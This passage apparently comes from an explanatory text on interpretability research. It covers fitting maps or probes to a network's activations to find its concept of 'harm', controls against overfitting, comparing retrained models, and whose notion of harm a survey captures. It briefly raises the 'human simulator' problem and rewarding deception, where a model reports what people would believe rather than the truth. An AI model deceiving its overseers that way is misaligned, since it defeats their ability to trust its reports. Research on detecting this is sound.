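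For borderline cases, the researcher can ask many people the same question twice, as McCloskey and Glucksberg did with furniture. If people know the facts but are divided over whether a cruel joke is harmful, the map should not return a confident answer. It should also distinguish this uncertainty about the concept from uncertainty about the facts, as when a story does not say whether a mushroom was poisonous. A single value of 0.5 for both would not show the difference.

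A map's complexity is easy to measure once the researcher has chosen a scale, but a linear map is not always simple. A linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers can fit any labels for 4,097 stories, unless the activations happen to be arranged in a special way. The untrained network is a useful control, because if the map can also identify "harm" from that network's activations, it has probably learned the concept from the labels.

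A retrained network may represent the same information in different coordinates, so its directions need not match the original's. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains how to carry a causal abstraction over to a new version of a model when a known reversible function connects the two versions. Such a function is rarely available after retraining, so the researcher would have to fit a second map and compare its results with the first map's, especially on cases that neither map was fitted to. Agreement would be evidence that the result does not depend on one random start, but it would not rule out the human simulator, which could be just as stable.

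Even if every measurement succeeds, the researcher still has to say whose concept the map is meant to represent. Some patients refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds and would regard a forced one as a grave harm, while a doctor might regard it as a rescue, and a map could match either view. The researcher also has to say what these people are assumed to know. A survey can measure "what patients would call harmful after reading their records", but a human simulator would give the same answers. Using "what they would call harmful if they knew all the facts" avoids rewarding deception, but no survey can measure it when some of the facts are available only to the machine.
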